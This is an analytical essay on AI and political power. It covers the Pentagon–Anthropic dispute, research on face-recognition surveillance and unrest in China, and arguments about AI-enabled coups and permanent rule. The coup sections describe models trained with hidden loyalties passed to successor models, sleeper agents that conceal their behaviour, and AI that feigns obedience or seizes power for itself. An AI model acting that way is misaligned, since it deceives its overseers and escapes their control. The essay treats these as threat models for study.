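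On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day of the president's order against the company, Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

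The Pentagon argued that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. The facts set out by the court show that the Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, which is much weaker evidence of domestic surveillance than a plan to watch Americans would be. The Pentagon's argument about who should decide also has some merit, because voters cannot remove the head of an AI company.

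But it matters what "lawful" includes. In a brief to the appeals court, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect and warned of the dangers of applying AI to it. Agencies buy some of that data from commercial brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone location data, did not believe it needed a warrant, and had searched the data of people in the United States five times in two and a half years. Using a model to combine location data with other purchased records for everyone in a city would be a much larger intrusion than five searches by hand, even if each purchase was legal.

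Even while the Pentagon was a customer, Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its restriction on surveillance and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

The courts have so far disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The court said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties. It noted that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

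Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a separate 2018 law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

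The two rulings concern different designations, so both can stand. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed several earlier rulings that had favoured the government.

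Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse data it has bought about Americans. Congress could settle the question. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order before buying such data, but the Senate never voted on it.

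## Whether AI helps a ruling party stay in power

The Chinese Communist Party had ruled for more than 60 years before its police bought face recognition on a large scale, and it might be just as secure today without the technology. To show that AI helps a ruling party stay in power, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. That requires the highest of the six evidence grades, a measured effect.

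Comparing protest counts between cities does not show whether face recognition reduces protests, because police buy surveillance where they expect trouble. A city where the technology cut protests from 50 a year to 30 would still have more than a calm city that has ten and never bought it.

### Police purchases and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to get round this problem. They followed Chinese prefectures, the level of government below a province, quarter by quarter. They searched nearly three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019 for those that police and other security bodies had given to any of 7,837 face-recognition companies. Their data on unrest covered 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 and came from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports.

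The researchers found that police bought more after unrest. When a prefecture had 18 more unrest events, a rise of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a number varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by roughly 0.7 contracts, or about 0.20 standard deviations.

Unrest and purchases could both rise for another reason, such as a local economic boom. The researchers therefore used the weather, since a storm can affect whether a crowd gathers but gives the police no direct reason to buy software. A statistical procedure chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, and the researchers used only the part of the unrest predicted this way. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38, but these published figures come from a single random split of the data. The median across 100 splits was 0.24, which is probably a more reliable estimate.

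They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, one standard deviation more protest-friendly weather came with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. One standard deviation more police AI cut this increase by 0.23, or about a quarter, from about 17 extra cases of unrest to 13. The reduction was significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions of the calculation, but only at the 10% level in the other two, including the simplest.

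Cameras alone made no detectable difference. A larger combined stock of cameras and AI weakened the effect of weather on unrest by about 60%, but in average weather, prefectures with more of both had more unrest. The most likely reason is that prefectures prone to unrest buy more surveillance, which the weather method did not fully correct for.

The researchers also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist. If the result arose only because well-run prefectures bought more technology and had less unrest, AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks should have shown the same pattern as police AI. The estimated effect of this non-police AI was −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Past unrest did not change the effect of the weather either (−0.01), so the result probably does not just reflect how places behave after earlier unrest.

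These tests support the view that police AI made the difference, but less strongly than they seem to. The gap between −0.23 and −0.04 could be due to chance. If the two estimates are independent, the gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for about two.

### What the study leaves open

Beraja and colleagues accept that the amount of AI each prefecture owned was not random, although the weather was close to it. They also report that weather alone did not predict local unrest well. Most of the predictive power came from combining local weather with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. Prefectures that tend to join national waves of protest may differ from others in ways that also affect what their police buy. The reason some weather encourages unrest is also unclear. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford summary of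 an earlier version, gives good weather as an example, but the strongest predictors in the published study include thunder.

Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. Chinese censorship could also distort the count. If cities that buy more face recognition also hide more news of unrest, AI will appear to have prevented events that went unreported. The researchers reply that censors have generally not suppressed news of local unrest, and that results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

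The purchase records are evidence of contracts but don't show whether police used what they bought. Some of the companies, such as Hikvision, also make hardware, so a police contract with one of them may not be for face recognition. The records also end in 2019, before police could use today's language models to read messages and case files.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether preventing protest keeps a party in power. The researchers write in the paper's abstract that AI innovation "entrenches the regime", but in a footnote they say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI "(yet)", only that AI provides part of its capacity for coercion. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* also quotes them as saying they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest.

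Iran's government survived mass protests that its AI surveillance had not prevented. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how the government installed AI cameras to catch women without headscarves, yet in January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The government stayed in power through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

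Many rulers lose power to their own colleagues without any mass protest. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed about two thirds of them. A study of street unrest provides little evidence about that danger.

### Later studies

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, comes closest to an independent check. It compares the locations of 136,330 protests with those of cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view images of China. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. They reduced protests within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched places, but some of those protests seem to have moved a few streets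 away.

This agrees with Beraja and colleagues' conclusion that cameras matter mainly when software can identify the people they film. The much larger set of protests also makes it less likely that the earlier result came from a quirk of GDELT. But the link between face recognition and fewer protests across cities is only an association. Earlier research on digital surveillance and protest has also produced inconsistent findings, according to the paper.

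Some of the effect may come from watching officials. China divides neighbourhoods into small "grids", each with workers who check on households and settle disputes. These workers can neglect their rounds or invent their reports. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, used 51,611 procurement contracts to study cities that track grid workers through their phones and make them upload live photographs. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) reports that protests fell significantly in cities that adopted this monitoring. If the cities that buy face recognition also tend to monitor their grid workers, a study that measures only one of these practices could attribute their combined effect to it.

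The effect may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, compared Chinese survey answers around two pilot surveillance projects. They argue that surveillance makes people follow rules more closely at first, but less so as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying. Compliance with everyday rules differs from willingness to protest, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a short-term effect will last for decades.

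### How better information could help a ruler

A dictator usually doesn't know who would organise a revolt. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that this ignorance makes rulers more generous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county has 100 people who would organise a protest and 10,000 who would join one. Detaining an organiser costs 20,000 yuan, and keeping a potential follower content costs 500 yuan a year in benefits. If the police can identify only ten organisers, the other 90 can still start a protest, so the county pays 5 million yuan a year in benefits to keep the followers from joining. If surveillance identifies all 100, the county can detain them for 2 million yuan and cut the benefits.

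Xu tested this idea on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that first linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in repression and welfare between counties that had it and counties that did not. In counties with the system, spending on police and courts rose, arrests of political activists increased, and provision of public goods fell. The central government paid for most of the system, so its cost does not fully explain the extra local spending.

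The study has weaknesses. Xu inferred which places had finished the first phase early from awards that the police ministry gave for excellent work. About 40 prefectures won these awards, and their police might have been improving faster anyway. The data on activists' arrests come from a database of 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017, which certainly misses some. Much of the system consisted of ordinary databases and keyword searches, so the results concern digital surveillance in general more than AI.

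Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu reached a similar conclusion in 2021 with a mathematical model of a government and an opposition group. In the model, new technology helps both sides, since activists can use it to organise. But the government can act before the group mobilises, and better technology leads it to do so more often and more successfully. A fall in visible violence may therefore be a bad sign, because a government that stops groups from forming has fewer crowds to attack. Whether the model's assumptions hold in a particular country has to be measured separately.

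Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* describes optimists who think tools like Claude and ChatGPT could undermine dictatorships because they are hard to censor. The refusals that Pan and Xu found in Chinese chatbots make this argument less convincing for people who can only use approved services, though open-weight models are harder to police.

### Rulers misled by their own data

The opposite theory is that AI gives dictators false confidence. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued this in Foreign Affairs in 2022, in reply to the historian Yuval Harari. Harari had argued in 2018 that AI would turn dictators' habit of concentrating information in one place from a handicap into an advantage. They replied that the information would often be wrong. Farrell (2023) summarises their case in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to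 be*. Officials whose careers depend on good figures falsify them, and software trained on those figures repeats the errors. In a democracy, newspapers and opposition parties may expose such errors, but under a dictatorship fewer people can safely do so, and each round of decisions can make the errors worse. Farrell concedes that these were untested claims about what is plausible.

There is good evidence that fear changes what people tell the authorities, and even what they tell researchers. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that about 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the party when asked directly. In a list experiment, where respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones, support was between 50% and 70%. A model trained on the direct answers would greatly overestimate the party's popularity.

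Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested how this kind of fear affects censorship software. According to Farrell, he obtained a model that a Chinese social media company had used to rate the political sensitivity of posts, and ran it on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that the software was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. The drop was larger in a crisis, when people said things they had previously kept to themselves, so the software is least useful to censors at those times.

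Training on more posts from China hardly improved the results, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter did. Yang and Roberts conclude in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can help dictatorships build more repressive AI. Today's language models are probably better at recognising dissent, but they help much less with the problem Farrell and his colleagues described. A model can summarise 10,000 reports from village officials in a minute, but if the officials all wrote that everyone was content, its summary will repeat that claim.

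Zhang's findings are a partial answer, because a ruler can collect some data without trusting officials. A phone's location shows whether a grid worker visited a building, but not whether the residents told the worker the truth or whether the worker passed it on.

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that a ruler must choose between two kinds of mistake. Software that flags people on slight suspicion leads the police to harass many innocent people and make enemies, while software that flags only strong suspects lets real opponents escape. They think AI can reliably confirm the identity of somebody the police already suspect, but is much worse at finding unknown opponents among millions. In their example, a 99% accurate system scanning a million people would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

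The claim that better technology cannot solve this goes too far. A second check with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms to about 100, provided the two checks' mistakes were unrelated. In practice, both might rely on the same distorted data. But a ruler who does not mind 100 wrongful police visits could consider the system a success.

China's health code was a phone app that gave people a green, yellow or red status during the Covid pandemic. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Nationwide protests against Covid controls followed in November, and the government dropped most of the controls in December. The episode shows that local officials can abuse such a system in ways that add to public anger. It is weaker evidence that AI endangers the party, because the code was a fairly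 simple tool, the lockdowns caused much of the anger, and the authorities later detained some of the protesters.

### Repression and innovation

Beraja and colleagues argue that repression also improves the technology, which could let a ruler's advantage grow. They studied companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture that had just had more unrest than usual. Over the next two years, these companies released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. In five of six versions of the calculation, the increase was significantly larger than for companies whose first contract, in a prefecture with similar unrest, came from a non-police body such as a hospital.

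Access to state surveillance data is a likely reason. A 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province called for a face-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. Few private customers could offer as much data. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* reports that David Yang, who co-wrote the study, attributes Chinese companies' lead in face recognition to the surveillance data they receive from the state. A company can use what it learns from police video to build a better product for shops.

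The researchers measured this by counting registered software releases, most of which they consider small improvements. They also studied the two halves of the cycle separately. Police AI seems to have reduced unrest, and police contracts seem to have led to more software, but the researchers did not test whether the additional software later made the police more effective. They also could not tell whether the growth of face recognition took engineers and money away from other kinds of AI.

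The cycle is probably weaker for language models. Police camera footage does little to improve a model that learns from text, and censorship leaves less honest text to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes the same cycle between surveillance and innovation, but also discusses how censorship and surveillance might hinder research.

Democracies also fund work that leads to commercial technology. Beraja and colleagues mention DARPA, the Pentagon research agency whose work led to the internet. By the government test, much of the boost to innovation could therefore remain under a constrained government, while courts and elections would prevent much of the use of face recognition against peaceful protesters.

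### Separating AI from other explanations

China's streets could be quiet because incomes have grown, because people are proud of their country, or because police and informers are everywhere. Minxin Pei, a political scientist interviewed in Rachel Cheung's *Surveillance State* (2024), argues that the party's control depends less on face recognition than on the people who do the watching. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that a foreign government would gain from buying Chinese equipment but could not match China without similar political organisation.

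These causes are hard to separate because they changed together. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe how digital surveillance grew after 2012 alongside neighbourhood organisations, tighter censorship and a wider crackdown on civil society. Still, each explanation leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
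| AI | Protest falls when the software starts working, and not where its delivery is late | Start dates that depend on suppliers' delays |
| Economic growth | Protest rises when local jobs disappear, whatever the police own | Factory closures in places with similar surveillance |
| Nationalism | Real support rises across the country during a dispute with a foreign power | Repeated list experiments |
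| Ordinary policing | Protest falls where officers make more visits, even without new software | Staff numbers, patrol records and case files |

Beraja and colleagues' main result hardly changed when they controlled for each prefecture's economic output, government revenue and police hiring. After buying AI, police forces hired fewer people and gave a larger share of the new staff desk jobs, which makes it less likely that extra patrols caused the fall in unrest. But hiring figures do not count informers or grid workers, so ordinary policing could still explain some of the effect.

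Comparing prefectures also cannot show how much AI matters relative to causes that affect the whole country. If nationalism calmed every prefecture equally, it would not distort the comparison, but its effect would not show up either. The same applies to the party's history. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, mentioned in a comment on Farrell's post, think that revolution and civil war gave the party a loyal elite and close ties to the army. A quarter less unrest in bad weather could make hardly any difference to a government this secure, even if it could matter a great deal to a weak one.

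The best natural experiment would be a delay unrelated to politics. For example, a chip shortage might mean that half the prefectures in a province received face-recognition software a year later than the rest, although all had the same cameras and police budgets. If protest also began to fall a year later in those prefectures, that would be strong evidence that the software caused the fall. Researchers could then use police case files to study how, for instance by checking whether officers found an organiser through a face match, an informer or a neighbour's complaint.

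Evidence about survival itself is much harder to find, because ruling parties rarely fall and each country has only one government at a time. In cross-country research, dictatorships that rely more on digital repression tend to last longer, but it is not established that repression is the reason, since secure governments may have more money for technology. An assessor can learn more from events that usually come before a fall, such as senior officials changing sides or soldiers refusing to shoot. If AI surveillance made these less common during crises of similar severity, that would be better evidence of entrenchment than a drop in protests.

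## Whether AI could make a ruler's hold permanent

A ruler needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will enforce decrees and engineers who will keep the power running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines could have done those officers' job, the plotters might have won, and might then have been very hard to remove.

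### The dependence argument

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even dictators need supporters, who can abandon them, but would no longer need them if AI that followed the dictator's commands performed the key functions of the state. The argument's three premises and its conclusion differ in how much they rely on technology that does not yet exist.

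| Step | What is true now | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse | True of every government | Nothing |
| AI could do those people's work | AI does some staff work, such as sorting intelligence | Robots that can fight, guard and repair without people |
| Developers could make that AI loyal to one person or party | Training changes which orders a model refuses | Loyalty that holds in situations nobody has tested |
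| So the main check on rulers would weaken | Fewer people take part in some decisions | Loyal AI throughout the army and government, and opponents without AI to match it |

"Loyal" here means only that a system puts one person's or party's orders above the law and above everyone else's orders.

One person's refusal seldom stops a government. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the PLA's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters. The authorities jailed him, and his troops went in under other officers. Refusal checks a ruler only when many people refuse together, or when each expects the others to.

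AI could weaken this check without replacing everyone. In exercises, Maven let a far smaller targeting staff do the same work, so fewer people could object to a target. But replacing the troops who guard a ministry or break up a crowd would require robots that no army appears to have.

Nobody has shown that a developer could train an army of machines to stay loyal to one ruler during a constitutional crisis. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed only that a developer can build limits into a government's AI, and that the government can then change supplier.

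### Three ways AI could help a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider future AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that replace soldiers. They use "coup" to mean either a sudden seizure of power or a slower "executive coup", in which a head of state removes the checks on his own office. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela.

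AI could be openly loyal to the leaders of an institution. Suppose a country close to war is hurriedly buying robot soldiers. The head of state says they should obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds reasonable. The engineers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves a human operator to judge whether they are legal. If robots replaced the operators too, and also followed instructions without judging their legality, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

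A hidden loyalty would take more work. The chief executive of an AI company might replace his researchers with AI systems, then tell them to train the next generation to favour him while appearing to serve customers. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually the army would buy weapons that one of them had designed. Testing the weapons at purchase might then be too late. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their trained behaviour until they can act on it. But Davidson and his co-authors concede that such deception is currently basic and easy to discover, and that it would be hard to slip into a prominent model unnoticed.

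The third route is exclusive access to powerful systems. A few executives or officials with much better AI than anyone else could use it to outmanoeuvre their opponents, hack the army's robots or secretly build weapons of their own. The Forethought report predicts that rising costs, and AI that speeds up AI research, will leave fewer leading developers. This had not happened by October 2026, when the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were almost equally capable. Outsiders would find it harder to detect a concentration of power within a company, because developers use new models internally for months before releasing them.

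In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson suggests that machines loyal to the plotters could be enough for a coup even if they made up only 10% of an army, provided the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He infers this from *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled, for instance by seizing a radio station and announcing that they have won.

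He thinks robots openly loyal to a head of state could be enough for a coup without either of the other two routes. He is less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal machines already in place, because that relies on bolder assumptions about what superhuman AI could quickly build. Open loyalty is also the easiest route to look for, because an assessor can check whether a procurement rule or design document specifies whose orders a system must follow and what it should do if a court forbids an order.

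### How a coup differs from AI taking power for itself

Many researchers worry that AI could seize power for its own ends, and their argument has much the same structure as the one about a person using AI to seize power. In both, developers build very capable systems, governments and armies come to rely on them, tests miss a hidden objective, and the systems then act together. The arguments differ in whether a person planted the objective or it arose by accident during training.

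The two arguments differ most over motive. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems would seek power, but some people clearly do. Davidson told AXRP that this was one reason he ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of AI, after a takeover by AI itself. He thought extra work on coups would be more valuable because so few people study them. He did not base this judgement on a calculation.

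Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reliable AI would prevent a takeover by AI but could still help people seize power. Davidson accepts that making AI obedient would increase the danger of a coup if the success were widely known, since a sensible president would not hand the army to AI that everyone knew was unreliable. If the AI only seemed obedient, the coup might still succeed, and the AI might later remove the president.

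### Democracies and companies

Soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups, largely because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too. Machines would not show the same restraint unless someone designed them to. A US president could also argue that they must legally obey him, because the Constitution names him commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks designing them to do so would go against the Constitution's intent but is not confident that its text rules it out.

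This exposes a weakness in the government test, which is based on an imagined government under effective limits and depends on those limits lasting, because the technology might remove them. An assessor should therefore apply the test first to the country as it is and then to that country after it has automated its forces, and ask who could still stop its leader.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems in different regimes and finds some of the same conditions for abuse under every kind of government, such as overreliance on automation, centralised data and gaps in oversight. These conditions do not depend on advanced AI, so the study is better evidence about today's abuses than about robot armies.

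A company might also take over a state. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. A manufacturer would have needed soldiers to operate the weapons, and the army had other suppliers. A company that made autonomous weapons and supplied most of the army would face neither obstacle. Such a coup could happen without a government planning or wanting it, so it belongs with the general risks of AI, even though it would create a new and unaccountable ruler.

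### China's purges and its army newspaper

China offers a partial test of whether rulers still depend on people, because Xi Jinping has been removing senior officers while his army buys AI. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim points out that five of the six men Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are gone. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. By one estimate Lim cites, only about a fifth of the military's key posts are permanently filled.

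Xi has begun to fill some of the gaps. He promoted two officers to full general in July, according to Associated Press' *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026). In August, CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. The party raised Zhang Shengmin to its Politburo in October, but he was still the commission's only general, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

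*China's AI Arsenal* suggests that Chinese leaders do not fully trust their chain of command and may hope AI can make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, similarly describes AI war games and planning tools as China's substitute for combat experience. If these accounts are right, Xi could be starting to reduce his dependence on commanders.

Lim looked for this idea in the PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper. He collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. The number of articles explicitly stating that human commanders keep final authority over AI-enabled operations, or responsibility for them, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. He found almost no support for replacing commanders with AI.

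Much of the increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, and the share affirming the commander's authority rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. The number affirming that authority grew 3.4-fold, only slightly more than the number linking AI to command, which roughly tripled. The newspaper's editors have kept repeating an old position as their coverage grew, and there is little sign that the purges made them more insistent.

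Lim classified articles by words and nearby phrases, not by reading each one, so the counts only measure how often certain wording appears. Some matches might describe a foreign army's rules. Articles in an official newspaper also cannot show what officers believe or what Xi plans.

Even the official position has more than one plausible reading. Officers may be defending their jobs against machines or political interference. The party may want commanders to stay in charge because it can discipline a general but not a program. Articles that defended human command on operational grounds outnumbered those that cited party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because an operational argument can also serve a political purpose.

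Lim thinks the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines can compensate. But the Pentagon has also adopted AI rapidly, so armies can want it for reasons unrelated to purges. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that the newspaper called for faster adoption after seeing how AI was used against Iran. Competition with the United States could explain the purchases even if Xi trusted his generals.

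As far as public evidence shows, AI has replaced military commanders only in simulations. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese military scientists had built an "AI commander" for computer war games. They confined it to a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

The purges support the premise that rulers depend on people, since Xi would have little reason to worry about his generals' loyalty if he did not need them to obey. But he removed them without any visible revolt, which suggests that individual generals are a weak check on him. Lim's study also does not cover whether ordinary soldiers would fire on a crowd, which is the form of dependence that matters most for the party's survival.

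AI could also leave Xi dependent on his officers for honest reports. Lim argues that frightened officers send false reports to their superiors, and that planning software would then learn from those reports. He found no article that made this connection, though editors may have been unable to print one. The commission warned against "fabricated training results" in disciplinary rules it issued at the end of 2025, which is better evidence that false reports exist. The problem would be much smaller for software that tracks submarines from sensor data, but software that replaced a commander would need honest reports about which units were ready to fight.

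### What permanence would require

AI could help a regime last much longer without making it permanent. In an invented example, a regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. If AI halves the yearly risk, that rises to 28%, which would be a serious case of entrenchment. But for an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.07%, roughly a seventieth of the original risk. Using AI to prevent every popular revolt would not be enough if the ruler could still die, lose a power struggle, go bankrupt or lose a war.

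The economist Bryan Caplan thinks death is the main obstacle to permanent totalitarian rule, which tries to control almost every part of life. He wrote a chapter in 2008 on whether such rule could last. In passages he quotes in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, he points out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping relaxed controls after Mao's death. Caplan also argues that a regime that coexists with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and that these leaders may then stop believing in the system. He therefore fears technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards a world government that would leave no freer countries outside it.

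North Korea is a difficult case for this theory, because the Kim family has twice passed power from father to son without relaxing its rule much. One contributor to Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that dictators normally eliminate anyone as ruthless as themselves, whereas a family can choose an equally brutal heir. Another doubts that heredity selects for brutality very well.

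AI that obeyed only one person could make succession more dangerous, since his death would leave an army without a commander, and rivals would fight over who could give it new orders. Such AI may also harm a ruler's party even if it helps him. The Chinese Communist Party has changed its leader several times. Observers expect Xi to secure a fourth five-year term in about a year, according to Associated Press' *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026), but the party will eventually have to replace him, and AI that obeyed only him could make that harder.

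Power struggles could also continue while a ruler is alive. AI might help him find a disloyal minister, but the army, the police and the party might each have their own systems and use them against one another. To prevent this, he could make them all use a single system, but then a rival would need to capture only that one.

AI might make economic failure less dangerous for a ruler. The Forethought report compares AI with oil, which can free a government from relying on its citizens' taxes. A ruler whose income came from automated industry could ignore a strike and let living standards fall. He would still need electricity, spare parts and chips. The Chinese military's continued demand for Nvidia's chips shows how hard it can be to make all of these at home, although a country with its own chip industry would depend less on imports.

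Control at home also does not protect a ruler from a stronger neighbour. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* recounts that the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population but ruled for only four years. Vietnam invaded and drove them out. To be safe from invasion for centuries, a regime would have to dominate every possible rival or reach a lasting settlement with them. Davidson and his co-authors worry that rapid AI progress could give the leading country such dominance, and that whoever seized power there might effectively control the world.

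Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, explain how a regime might avoid the problem of succession altogether. They define lock-in as some set of values or goals keeping control of the future for an extremely long time. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors reinterpret the rules. A digital system could store an exact description of its founders' goals, keep copies in many places and correct errors by comparing them. AI systems could then run the institution, and newer versions could be checked against the originals for changes in aims. *AGI and lock-in* concludes that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible for institutions to pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

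They claim only that this would be possible, without saying it is likely. They assume that AI can reliably follow a complicated set of goals, and that the institution has enough power to defeat every outside threat. A police force with good face recognition falls far short of these conditions. But their argument shows that Caplan's historical examples are weak evidence about a world with such AI, because all the regimes he describes were run by people who aged and changed their minds.

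Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He acknowledged in Econlib (2008) that this involved guesswork. His figure predates modern AI and covers any route to a world government, so it is a poor estimate of the risk from a present-day state AI programme.

### Whether AI would make rulers less secure

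A ruler may not trust AI enough to depend on it. If Xi could not trust generals he had known for years, he might hesitate to trust software that few people understand. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found that they acknowledged malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. Rivalry could overcome this caution, since an army that fears losing a war may automate before it is ready. A frightened ruler might also rely on AI he considers unsafe if he thinks his officers are more dangerous.

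Some legal scholars go further and argue that AI will weaken authoritarian states. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) expects autonomous AI to escape the control of law and government everywhere, so even a strict dictatorship could not hold it to account. He points out that the threat of punishment does not influence such systems. His argument partly depends on the assumption that people cannot control advanced AI. He treats this as largely settled, but many AI researchers do not. If people can control it, a dictator might gain a great deal from machines that obey him without threats.

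Even so, obedient machines might protect a ruler less well than loyal people. A loyal bodyguard may protect the president from a treacherous general, but a robot that obeys whoever holds the right credentials will obey the general once he steals them. This would be a serious weakness, because dictators have lost power to insiders more often than to popular revolts. Engineers could require several people to approve an order, but the ruler would then depend on those people's cooperation again.

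Repression can also leave a ruler ignorant of how unpopular he is, but his opponents may be just as ignorant. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its mathematical model. If Singh is right that plotters need others to expect them to win, this uncertainty could hold them back. So a ruler's poor information about public opinion does not by itself show that he is in danger.

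Automation would also make a ruler dependent on a new group of people. A robot army would need engineers to repair it, update its software and protect it from hackers. A few hundred engineers are easier to watch and bribe than a million soldiers, but each could do far more damage, and one of them might secretly program the robots to follow his own orders. If the ruler had AI do the maintenance instead, he would have to rely on the AI systems themselves to check whether they were still under his control.

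## Risks that need both a state's aims and the technology's faults

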